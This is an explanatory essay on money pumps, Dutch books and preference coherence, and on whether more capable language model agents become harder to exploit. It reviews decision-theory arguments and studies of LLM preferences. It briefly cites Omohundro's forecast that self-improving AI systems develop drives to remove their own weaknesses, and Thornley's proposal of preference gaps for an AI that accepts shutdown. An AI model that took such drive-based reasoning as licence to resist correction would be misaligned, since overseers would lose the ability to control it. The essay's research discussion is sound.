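# Do more capable language model agents become less exploitable by money pumps?

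## What is a money pump, and how could a language model fall into one?

A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent worse off by its own standards, even though the agent accepts each trade. Decision theorists use the idea to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people have begun to let these programs negotiate and invest for them.

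Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that it will pay 1 dollar to swap any of these items for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 dollars. A trader who owns B and C makes it one offer after another:

| Trade | Agent gives | Agent receives | Agent then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A and $10 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | C and $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | B and $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | A and $7 |
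| 4 | A and $1 | C | C and $6 |
| 5 | C and $1 | B | B and $5 |
| 6 | B and $1 | A | A and $4 |

After two rounds, the agent has its original item back and 6 dollars less. The trader again owns B and C, has gained the 6 dollars, and took no risk. The agent preferred what it got in each swap to what it gave up, yet it would prefer its starting position to its final one.

This loss comes from a preference cycle, which can arise from preferences that each look sensible. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts to offer a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses the higher rank when it costs only $500 in salary, but the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so he collects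 $60 each time the candidate goes through all three and returns to the first.

For the pump to work, the agent must also care about money, or whatever else the trader charges, and have strong enough preferences to pay the price. It must also judge each offer separately. An agent that knows the whole schedule of offers can refuse an early trade, although Gustafsson argues that other pumps work on agents that look ahead.

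### Preferences and utility

A preference ranks one item relative to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas a word like "good" evaluates an item alone. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the agent in the table violates this requirement. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options, either one above the other or as exactly equal.

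Ranking two options exactly equal is different from having no ranking between them, and adding a small bonus to one option can show which is the case. If someone ranks two jobs exactly equal, an extra dollar a year on one of them should make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. For a finite set of options, complete and transitive preferences can always be represented by a utility function, provided that transitivity covers ties as well as strict preferences. One such function scores each option by how many others the agent ranks below it. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks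 A above B and above everything it ranks below B, so A gets a higher score. Only the order of the scores matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends on how far apart those utilities are as well as on their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent chooses between gambles as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. The third, independence, requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The fourth, continuity, requires that if an agent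 prefers A to B and B to C, it considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

The continuity axiom makes it possible to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. Given independence, these numbers determine how the agent ranks more complicated gambles. A cautious investor who turns down a risky bet with a high average payoff can still satisfy all four axioms, because the theorem does not require maximising money. A test that uses only fixed outcomes, with no gambles, cannot show that an agent maximises expected utility, because an agent with no cycles in its preferences among outcomes may still violate independence.

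An agent can also be exploited through its probabilities. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent, and will bet at those odds. A bettor sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 60 cents, and another that pays $1 if it does not, for 50 cents. The forecaster has paid $1.10 and will collect $1.00 whether or not it rains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own stated probabilities that loses it money whatever happens. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities, while a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Gustafsson treats Dutch-book arguments as the money-pump arguments that concern degrees of belief. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) separates the two when discussing language models, which is useful because a model could fix one kind of inconsistency and keep the other.

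### How researchers read preferences off a model

A language model works on text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If the only live answers are "A" and "B", with scores a and b, the probability of "A" is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/t)),

where t is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. With a score 2 points higher and a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" about 88 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is equivalent to a random utility model, a model in which each option has one underlying score and choices vary through independent noise added to the scores.

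That equivalence holds for one prompt at a time. The rule allows an option's score to change when the option moves from first place to second or is paired with a different alternative. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether a model's preferences are stable. They read the scores directly when a model's inner workings are public. For closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, they estimate the scores from repeated answers.

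The usual way to measure a model's preferences is forced choice, where the model must pick one of two options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt contains descriptions of two outcomes, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then ten more times with the order of the outcomes swapped. A model that picks the parrot nine times out of ten when it is listed first and seven times out of ten when it is listed second has a choice probability of 0.8 for the parrot.

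Swapping the order of the options matters because some models answer "A" whichever outcome is labelled "A". Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the model's way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that utility functions fitted to the averaged data predict the models' other choices better. But a model with a preferential gap, or one that had not compared the outcomes at all, would show the same habit, and forced choice cannot distinguish between these cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a format that adds two answers, one for equal preference and one for "depends" or "cannot decide". Any claim that a model's preferences are complete therefore depends heavily on which format the researchers chose.

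Other details of wording can also affect the answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) presented every pair of options in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels in place of "A" and "B".

When a model's choices are probabilistic, its answers can also form a cycle by chance. Suppose a model is exactly 50–50 on each of the three pairs in a triple, and we record one answer per pair. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. Researchers therefore often check whether the majority answers form a cycle, or fit a random utility model and test how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues take the second approach, using a model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread.

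### From inconsistent answers to lost money

A cycle found by these methods may not lead to a loss, because most studies ask each question in a fresh conversation. A language model on its own carries nothing from one conversation to the next. As *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains, earlier messages affect a reply only if someone places them in the model's context, the text it receives as input. Answers from separate conversations are in this respect like responses to a poll, which can form a cycle even when no respondent's own preferences do. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Chawla and colleagues propose that a single model may behave like such an electorate, drawing on several orderings that are each free of cycles. A user who asks once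 would then see only one of these orderings.

An experiment from May 2026, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, has the same difficulty. It asked four models which of two gambles they preferred and, in separate calls with no shared memory, what price they would sell each gamble for. The models often chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found this reversal within individual people, whereas this experiment compared separate calls, and its author lists a test within one session as future work.

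Inconsistent choices by one agent in one episode are better evidence of exploitability than inconsistent answers from separate conversations, and the two may differ. By the third trade in the table, the first two are in the agent's context, so it might notice that it is about to buy back what it started with. But the earlier trades could also make its choices less consistent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 model sometimes answered the same question differently depending on the conversation that came before it. The role a model is given may also affect its answers. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear why answers given as a weather forecaster should agree with those given in another role.

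A money pump can still work across fresh conversations. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that Dutch books and money pumps work only against agents that make their decisions separately instead of jointly. A company that runs a model in hundreds of separate sessions, all spending from one account, has built such an agent. A trader could sell C to one session, B to another and A to a third, and the account would be 3 dollars down even though no session had made an inconsistent choice.

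A model incurs an actual loss only when a trader offers it a deal at a price and it accepts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, and that the "profits" they report measure incoherence. A model may also not act on the preferences it states. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, but its title indicates a gap between those utilities and what the models do.

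High average consistency can also make a model look less exploitable than it is. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even if only one triple in a thousand contained a cycle, there would be about 20,000 cycles that a trader could exploit. If a trader finds one, the person or firm that the model acts for loses the money, as Buchanan and Foster point out.

### What counts as a more capable model

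Studies measure capability by parameter count, benchmark score or model generation, and the choice affects what a trend can show. Parameter count is the number of values in a model that are set by training. It gives the cleanest comparison within one family, such as the Qwen2.5 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested in *Utility Engineering* at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, because the developer trained them in broadly similar ways. Companies seldom publish the parameter counts of their closed models. A benchmark score can place open and closed models on one scale, and *Utility Engineering* uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. But a score reflects training data and methods as well as size. Model generation, such as GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o, is the least precise measure, since almost everything may change between releases.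 The newest models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024, several generations ago.

Reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, needs to be recorded separately because the same model with the same parameters can choose differently when it is on. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the prompt tells the model to reply with a single letter when thinking is off, and to take its time and then state its answer when thinking is on. In the gamble experiment, choices and prices disagreed 48.4 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest, with no change of model. Someone comparing an older model that answers at once with a newer one that thinks first could easily mistake the effect of reasoning time for an effect of size. Andrews and Sarkar ran their fifteen models at each provider's default reasoning setting, so differences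 between the models may partly reflect those defaults.

We need evidence on whether more capable agents lose less to a trader who looks for their inconsistencies. If they do, we also need to know whether size, reasoning time or training is responsible.

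## Does avoiding sure losses require a utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to four axioms, but it does not involve losses. To conclude that an agent needs a utility function to avoid sure losses, we would also have to show, for each axiom, that a trader can inflict such a loss on any agent that violates it. Gustafsson tries to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates any one of the axioms must, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. He requires the agent to know the offers because even a rational agent can lose to a trader who knows more.

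### Cycles and foresight

The agent from the earlier example prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A⁻ is A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. In the standard pump, the trader charges only for the last swap, from B to A⁻, and leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer.

The usual objection is that an agent with foresight would not accept all three swaps. It can use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At the third offer it would swap B for A⁻. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A⁻, so it would refuse and keep C, which it prefers. That makes the first offer a plain swap of A for C, which it accepts. The agent makes one trade and pays nothing, even though its preferences are still cyclic.

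Rabinowicz answers with a trader who does not go away. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that each swap costs 1 dollar and the agent starts with A and 10 dollars. There are three rounds, and if the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round. The result depends only on how many swaps the agent makes:

| Swaps made | Agent ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and $10 |
| 1 | C and $9 |
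| 2 | B and $8 |
| 3 | A and $7 |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, but prefers the top row to the bottom one. In the last round it will swap whatever it holds, because no rounds follow. In the second round it knows it will swap in the third, so swapping now would move its final result down a row, which it prefers, and it swaps. In the first round it expects to swap twice more whether or not it swaps now. Refusing would leave it with B and $8, while swapping will leave it with A and $7, which it prefers. It therefore swaps three times and loses $3, even though it foresaw every swap. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of items and rounds, as long as the payments never become large enough to reverse a preference.

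This argument has a weak point. The agent must trust itself to choose rationally even in rounds that it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson shows that if it expects to behave foolishly after a foolish move, refusing the first trade can be the right choice, and the pump fails. He therefore uses a different decision tree, in which the trader asks for the payment first:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What it chooses |
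|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay to keep A | Ends with A⁻ | Goes to offer 2 | Accepts, because it prefers A⁻ to B |
| 2. Swap A for B | Ends with B | Goes to offer 3 | Accepts, because it prefers B to C |
| 3. Swap A for C | Ends with C | Ends with A | Accepts, because it prefers C to A |

The last column has to be worked out from the bottom up. The agent would take C at offer 3, so refusing offer 2 means getting C instead of B. It would therefore take B at offer 2, so refusing offer 1 means getting B instead of A⁻. The agent therefore pays at offer 1, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

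In this tree, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings, so the agent needs to trust itself only while it has made no irrational choice. Suppose it could reach offer 3 without making one. It would take C there, so refusing offer 2 would have meant giving up B for C, which is irrational. The agent therefore cannot reach offer 3 rationally, and the same reasoning rules out refusing offer 1. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every outcome includes a little more money, the trader can add further demands for payment before these offers and raise the total above $1,000,000.

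The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that such an agent never chooses badly. As Rabinowicz reports the objection, the agent at the first offer controls only its present move and can merely predict the later ones. It cannot choose at that point to refuse every offer, so it does not pass over a better option. It pays something like a tax on its preferences. Rabinowicz replies with a modified case in which the agent could settle the whole sequence at the start but decides offer by offer anyway, as people usually do. Gustafsson replies that his target is the agent's preferences and not its first choice, since the cycle in those preferences stops the agent from carrying out a plan to refuse everything. Levi's objection matters to whether the agent is irrational, but it does not prevent the agent from losing money.

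### From gaps to a loss

An agent without cyclic preferences may still lack a utility function, because it may have preferential gaps. Gustafsson considers an agent that prefers A to A⁻, which is A minus some money, but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader offers it B for A, and then A⁻ for B. Its preferences don't rule out either swap, and if it makes both, it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

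However, the agent need not make both swaps. It may stop after the first, and then the trader has only exchanged B for A, which he may not have wanted. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He also argues that a rational agent would refuse the first swap, because it cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A and may lead to A⁻, which is worse.

That caution protects the agent here, but Gustafsson then uses it to build a pump that does force a loss. Let A⁻⁻ be A minus a slightly larger payment, and B⁻ be B minus a small one, with all the payments too small to close the gap between the A options and the B options. The agent again starts with A:

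| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What a cautious agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a little to keep A | Ends with A⁻ | Goes to offer 2 | Accepts, because refusing may lead to A⁻⁻ |
| 2. Pay more to keep A | Ends with A⁻⁻ | Goes to offer 3 | Either, because it has no preference between A⁻⁻ and B |
| 3. Swap A for B | Ends with B | Goes to offer 4 | Accepts, because refusing may lead to B⁻ |
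| 4. Swap A for B⁻ | Ends with B⁻ | Ends with A | Either, because it has no preference between A and B⁻ |

Reasoning backward from the last offer again, a cautious agent expects to end with A⁻⁻ or B if it refuses offer 1. It considers A⁻⁻ worse than A⁻ and doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so the agent pays.

The rest of Gustafsson's programme depends on this argument. His case for transitivity assumes completeness, his case for the version of independence that the theorem needs assumes both, and his case for continuity assumes the other three axioms. To see why the case for transitivity needs completeness, suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and ranks A and C equal. A small payment breaks the tie, so the agent prefers C to A⁻. It also prefers A⁻ to B and B to C, so its preferences form a cycle and the earlier pump works. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, a small payment need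 not produce a preference, so there need not be a cycle. Only the completeness argument rules out such gaps.

### A policy that protects gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid these losses by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down.

Suppose the trader offers B for A and then A⁻ for B. If the agent takes B, it has turned down A. Because it ranks A⁻ below A, the rule then forbids the second swap. The agent therefore ends up with B, or with A if it refuses the first swap. It ranks neither below A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

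The rule also works in the tree with four offers. The agent turns down A⁻ at offer 1. It must then refuse offer 2, because it ranks A⁻⁻ below A⁻. At offer 3 it may take B. If it turns down B, it must also refuse offer 4, because it ranks B⁻ below B. It therefore either takes B or keeps A, and pays nothing in either case. It can foresee this at offer 1, so it no longer has the cautious agent's reason for paying.

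The rule never makes such an agent choose against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it choose against a preference only by forbidding Y, which it ranks below X, and leaving it with Z, which it ranks below Y. By transitivity, the agent also ranks Z below X. Both options were therefore worse than X, and an agent that knew this in advance would have taken X.

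An agent with cyclic preferences gets no such guarantee. If it follows the rule in the pump where payment comes first, it refuses A⁻ and then B. At offer 3 the rule forbids C, which the agent ranks below B, so the agent keeps A and pays nothing. But it prefers C to A at that point, so the rule saves its money by making it act against its preference.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in 2023, formalises the defence of preferential gaps. Elliott Thornley had proposed using such gaps to build an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps make an agent follow strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than another strategy available to it. The article's theorems state that agents with gaps avoid such strategies if they follow a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An option is maximal if the agent prefers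 no available alternative to it. An agent that applied this test to each offer separately could swap A for B and then B for A⁻, so a rule that protects the agent has to take account of the whole sequence.

An agent that protects itself in this way can look as if it has no gaps in its preferences. If it swaps A for B and then refuses A⁻, an observer could explain both choices by saying that it ranks B at least as high as A. On another occasion, though, the same agent might start with B and accept A⁻ for it. No utility function over these items fits all of its choices, because B would have to score at least as high as A, and A⁻ at least as high as B, even though A scores higher than A⁻. Avoiding sure losses is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a utility function.

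### Should earlier refusals matter?

Gustafsson rejects such defences. He argues that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, not on what it could have had earlier. He examines several ways an agent can be resolute, which means sticking to a plan for the plan's sake.

A resolute agent might follow its plan even when it would prefer not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The agent might instead change its preferences to suit the plan, but this stops the loss only by giving up the preferences that caused it, so he concludes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". For the same reason, he is not troubled by experiments in which people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. Or adopting the plan might make it impossible to deviate,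 as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But binding itself is an extra option that the original decision tree did not contain, and we can design a tree in which that option costs too much to be worth taking.

These are good replies to someone defending cyclic preferences, but they do not apply to an agent with preference gaps. Such an agent never prefers to leave its plan, so it can keep to it without acting against a preference, changing its preferences or binding itself to the plan. Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to follow a plan whenever they do not prefer to abandon it, but he denies that it does. An agent that has refused B and must now choose between A and B⁻ had a reason to avoid planning for B⁻ while it could still get B. Now that B is gone, he thinks that letting that reason count would be like letting a sunk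 cost count.

Even if Gustafsson is right that accepting B⁻ at that point is not irrational, refusing it is not irrational either, and an agent that always refuses keeps its money. His caution principle is harder to accept for such an agent. It forbids swapping A for B when A⁻ may be offered next, even if the agent knows it would turn A⁻ down, in which case swapping carries no risk.

The two sides also use the argument for different purposes. Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, and he does not claim that agents are likely to meet a money pump or that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects. Someone who wants to predict whether an agent will lose money has to consider every habit that could prevent the loss, whether or not rationality requires it. For that purpose, the policy is enough to answer the completeness argument. It also weakens the later arguments that assume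 completeness, including the one for full-strength independence.

### What the agent has preferences about

A person who buys a return ticket on a scenic railway ends up back where they started with less money, but they haven't been exploited, because they wanted the journey. Similarly, an agent that pays to go from A to C to B and back to A might enjoy the trading, in which case it gets what it paid for. If we describe its options as whole histories, it prefers "go round once and pay 3 dollars" to "keep A and pay nothing", and that preference need not be part of a cycle.

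Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice says that staying at home would seem cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if the alternative were Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options for him, one that seems cowardly and one that doesn't, and the cycle disappears once we separate them.

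We cannot allow this move every time. As Levy notes, following Broome, if we could explain away every apparent cycle by dividing the options more finely, no agent could ever violate the ban on cycles. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Maurice may care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home can count as different. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one could have had A for free, so he does not count "A⁻ when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome from A⁻. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, because it restricts what an agent may care about. Someone who rejects this restriction can also reject the money-pump argument.

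In an earlier version of the argument, Gustafsson imagined the agent choosing once from A, B and C together, with no trader. Whatever it chose, it would prefer another option. Levy also objects to this version, replying that an agent's preferences between pairs need not determine how it ranks all three options together, because the wider menu may change how it sees them. For example, Maurice can happily choose Rome when offered all three holidays. Rabinowicz similarly calls a cycle benign if the agent can still find something worth choosing from the whole set. But a benign cycle doesn't protect the agent from a trader who makes offers one at a time, because the agent then never faces the whole set.

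Anyone testing an agent for money pumps therefore has to fix the options before trading starts. One way is to trade claims on items that the agent will receive on a set date. Suppose an agent holds a voucher for A, redeemable on Friday, and cares only about which item it gets then and how much money it has left. If by Thursday it has paid a total of 3 dollars to swap its voucher for C, then for B, then for A again, it has lost 3 dollars by its own standards. Even this test is uninformative if the agent also likes trading for its own sake.

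### Which violations still lead to a sure loss?

Even if Gustafsson's arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence all succeed, an agent can violate continuity, and so fail to maximise expected utility, and still avoid sure losses. For example, someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Gustafsson describes a general rule on which an agent compares gambles by their chance of the worst outcome and considers better outcomes only to break ties. The rule satisfies the other three axioms, and he notes that no money pump can inflict a sure loss on an agent that follows it. A trader can at most charge the agent a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, so Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity "almost" a money-pump argument.

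The table shows how each violation affects three kinds of agent, assuming the options are fixed and the payments are small. Independence is covered later because testing it requires gambles.

| Violation | Judges each offer alone | Looks ahead but ignores earlier refusals | Looks ahead and never takes anything worse than what it turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | Loses to the standard pump | Loses if the trader asks for payment first or repeats his offers | Can keep its money, but may have to act against a preference |
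| Preferential gap | May lose, but nothing forces it to | Loses to the four-offer pump if it is cautious | Keeps its money without acting against a preference |
| Continuity violation, other axioms satisfied | No sure loss | No sure loss | No sure loss |

An agent that satisfies all four axioms can still suffer a sure loss if it doesn't look ahead. Gustafsson imagines a trader who offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. If the agent accepts every trade, it must return all the money and pay an extra charge. Each trade looks like an improvement, so an agent that never looks ahead accepts them all and loses money. With foresight, it would see that accepting every trade leads to a loss, so rationality cannot require accepting them all.

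Memory matters most to an agent with gaps in its preferences, because it is protected only if it knows what it has turned down. If a company's sessions share one account, as in the earlier example, one session may swap A for B, and another, which starts with B and has no record of A, may then swap B for A⁻. Neither session has gone against a preference or broken the rule, yet the company ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. To prevent this, the sessions would need a shared record of refused options, or the model would need preferences without gaps.

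## Why might greater capability bring coherent preferences, and why might it not?

Gustafsson's arguments concern what rationality requires, but an agent can violate those requirements indefinitely. Preferences are coherent, as we use the term here, if they satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. To predict that more capable AI systems will have coherent preferences, we also need to identify something that would make the systems more consistent as they improve.

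### The forecast

The prediction goes back to Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems will develop certain drives whatever their goals are. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) notes that a preference cycle can waste time and energy even without a trader, as when someone drives in circles between three cities. Competitors have an incentive to find such flaws, and natural selection tends to remove them, but both act only on flaws that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to go further, looking for all its weaknesses and removing those it can fix without using too many resources.

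Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, developed the idea on the website Arbital. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the system need not rewrite itself, because its programmers may notice the waste or its training may reward it for avoiding waste. We can set out the forecast as four premises:

1. An agent that violates the axioms loses resources in some situations.
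2. The agent, its developers or its training will detect these losses and act on them.
3. Removing the cause costs less than the losses do.
4. An agent that has removed the causes will choose as if it maximised expected utility.

The earlier pumps support the first premise for preference cycles, and Arbital gives an example for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a switch is set to the 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone with these preferences pays a penny to move it to the 9 per cent chance of $5 million. A ten-sided die then gives them a one in ten chance of staying in the running. If they stay in, they face the choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back.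 If they don't, they get nothing wherever the switch is set, and have still lost the first penny. Someone who looked ahead could avoid this particular loss by refusing to pay at the start.

Yudkowsky expects that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent, because the agent can easily find and remove any that people can easily find. This is a weaker claim than perfect coherence. But *AI prediction case study 5* points out about Omohundro's version of the argument that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to become a maximiser; that conclusion depends on the argument's other premises.

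### Does training penalise a cycle?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. It never compares the model's answer about A and B with its answers about B and C and about C and A, so it does not treat a cycle as an error. Training may even favour a cycle. If the text came from the electorate described earlier, whose majority preferences form a cycle, a model that predicted these voters perfectly would favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

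Many developers then train the model on human judgements of its replies. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the usual methods assume a reward function, which scores behaviour with a single number, can represent human preferences. Such scores rule out cycles among replies to the same prompt. But a model could still score well by answering "A" to "A or B?", "B" to "B or C?" and "C" to "C or A?", because these are different prompts.

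Reinforcement learning on tasks comes closest to the conditions the forecast depends on. The model acts, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Suppose a developer scores a purchasing agent on what it has bought and how much money it has left. An agent that spends 3 dollars on trades that leave it with the same goods it started with will score worse than one that makes no trades, so training discourages circular trades. But this pressure applies directly only to the goods and prices in the training tasks. It need not affect how the model ranks unrelated outcomes, such as a pet parrot and legal rights for AIs.

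Training can also push a model away from expected utility. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) considers a painkiller that would cure a patient's headache but has a 50 per cent chance of killing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system when the patient recovers and punishes it severely when the patient dies. Barrington suggests punishing the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. The resulting system would refuse certain risks whatever the benefit. Barrington shows that it would violate the independence axiom but lose no reward by doing so, so training would not push it to change.

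Arbital acknowledges that the forecast may fail for a particular inconsistency if some form of training can produce a highly capable agent while overlooking that inconsistency, and the agent does not remove it by itself. Next-token prediction looks like this kind of training. A language model in ordinary use cannot easily remove its own inconsistencies, because its parameters stay fixed. If it notices that it has paid 3 dollars for nothing, it can refuse the next trade, but by default the lesson will not carry over to the next conversation.

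### Who offers the trades, and what does consistency cost?

Competitors put pressure on an agent only if they find its inconsistencies and profit from them. Few people offer a chatbot C for A, then B for C. A more realistic loss resembles an example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021). An assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

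The user bears this loss, not the model. Grace argues that users and makers would still have an incentive to fix such an assistant, because they don't want to waste money. But the user first has to notice the loss, and the developer has to hear about it and trace it to inconsistent preferences rather than to something like bad arithmetic. The problem would be much easier to notice if a trader found a way to repeat the loss thousands of times.

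Some inconsistencies may cause losses too small to justify the effort of removing them. A model could avoid every cycle among 500 outcomes by storing a fixed score for each one, which is easy. But it has to work out what each description of an option means before it can apply a score, and users can describe options in endlessly many ways.

Probabilities are even harder to keep coherent. In an example from Arbital, A is a mathematical theorem and B is a smaller result that helps to prove it. An agent asked about A alone may consider it unlikely. If it is then asked about A and B together, it may see how the proof could go and give a higher probability, even though A and B together cannot be more likely than A. To rule out all such mistakes, the agent would have to think of every useful smaller result in advance. Yudkowsky therefore grants in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*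 (2017) that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems.

Humans are some evidence that the pressure toward coherence can be weak. Grace observes that after hundreds of thousands of years, we are still not coherent and still make the inconsistent choices between gambles described above. But she warns against inferring too much from this, since well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans just as long.

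Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and other critics such as Adam Bales, reject the idea that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They consider expected utility theory only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave, and propose building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but do not fit into one utility function. For example, a system might rank flights consistently when it books travel and sentences consistently when it edits text, without ranking flights against sentences.

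An agent can also stop losing money without becoming fully coherent. It can follow the rule that protects preferential gaps, or, if it has a preference cycle, it could refuse to buy back what it has just sold. When training punishes only the loss, either habit avoids the punishment. The fourth premise is the weakest because pressure against losses can produce an agent that is hard to exploit but still has no utility function.

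### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every possible agent maximises expected utility in some sense, so knowing that an agent does so doesn't help us predict its behaviour. Grace's version of his argument uses the example of a creature twitching on the ground. We can assign utility 1 to every history in which the creature does exactly what it would in fact do at each moment, and 0 to every other history. The creature's behaviour then guarantees the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility. The same construction works for an agent that pays 3 dollars to go from A back to A, and for a model that always picks the first option in a list.

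The construction works because the utility function can assign a separate number to every possible history. We can fill in those numbers only once we know how the agent behaves, so they don't help us predict its next choice. If utility can depend only on which of 500 outcomes the model gets, we have 500 numbers to explain choices between 124,750 pairs. A single strict preference cycle then shows that no such function fits exactly. We should also require the same function to fit regardless of the prompt's wording or the order of the options. With these restrictions, evidence can show that the forecast is false.

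Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that the forecast is about what is likely, and few agents want to perform one exact sequence of twitches. She also thinks that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an assistant that wants its user to have both money and a good gym membership has a reason to change its behaviour, unlike one that simply likes accepting offers.

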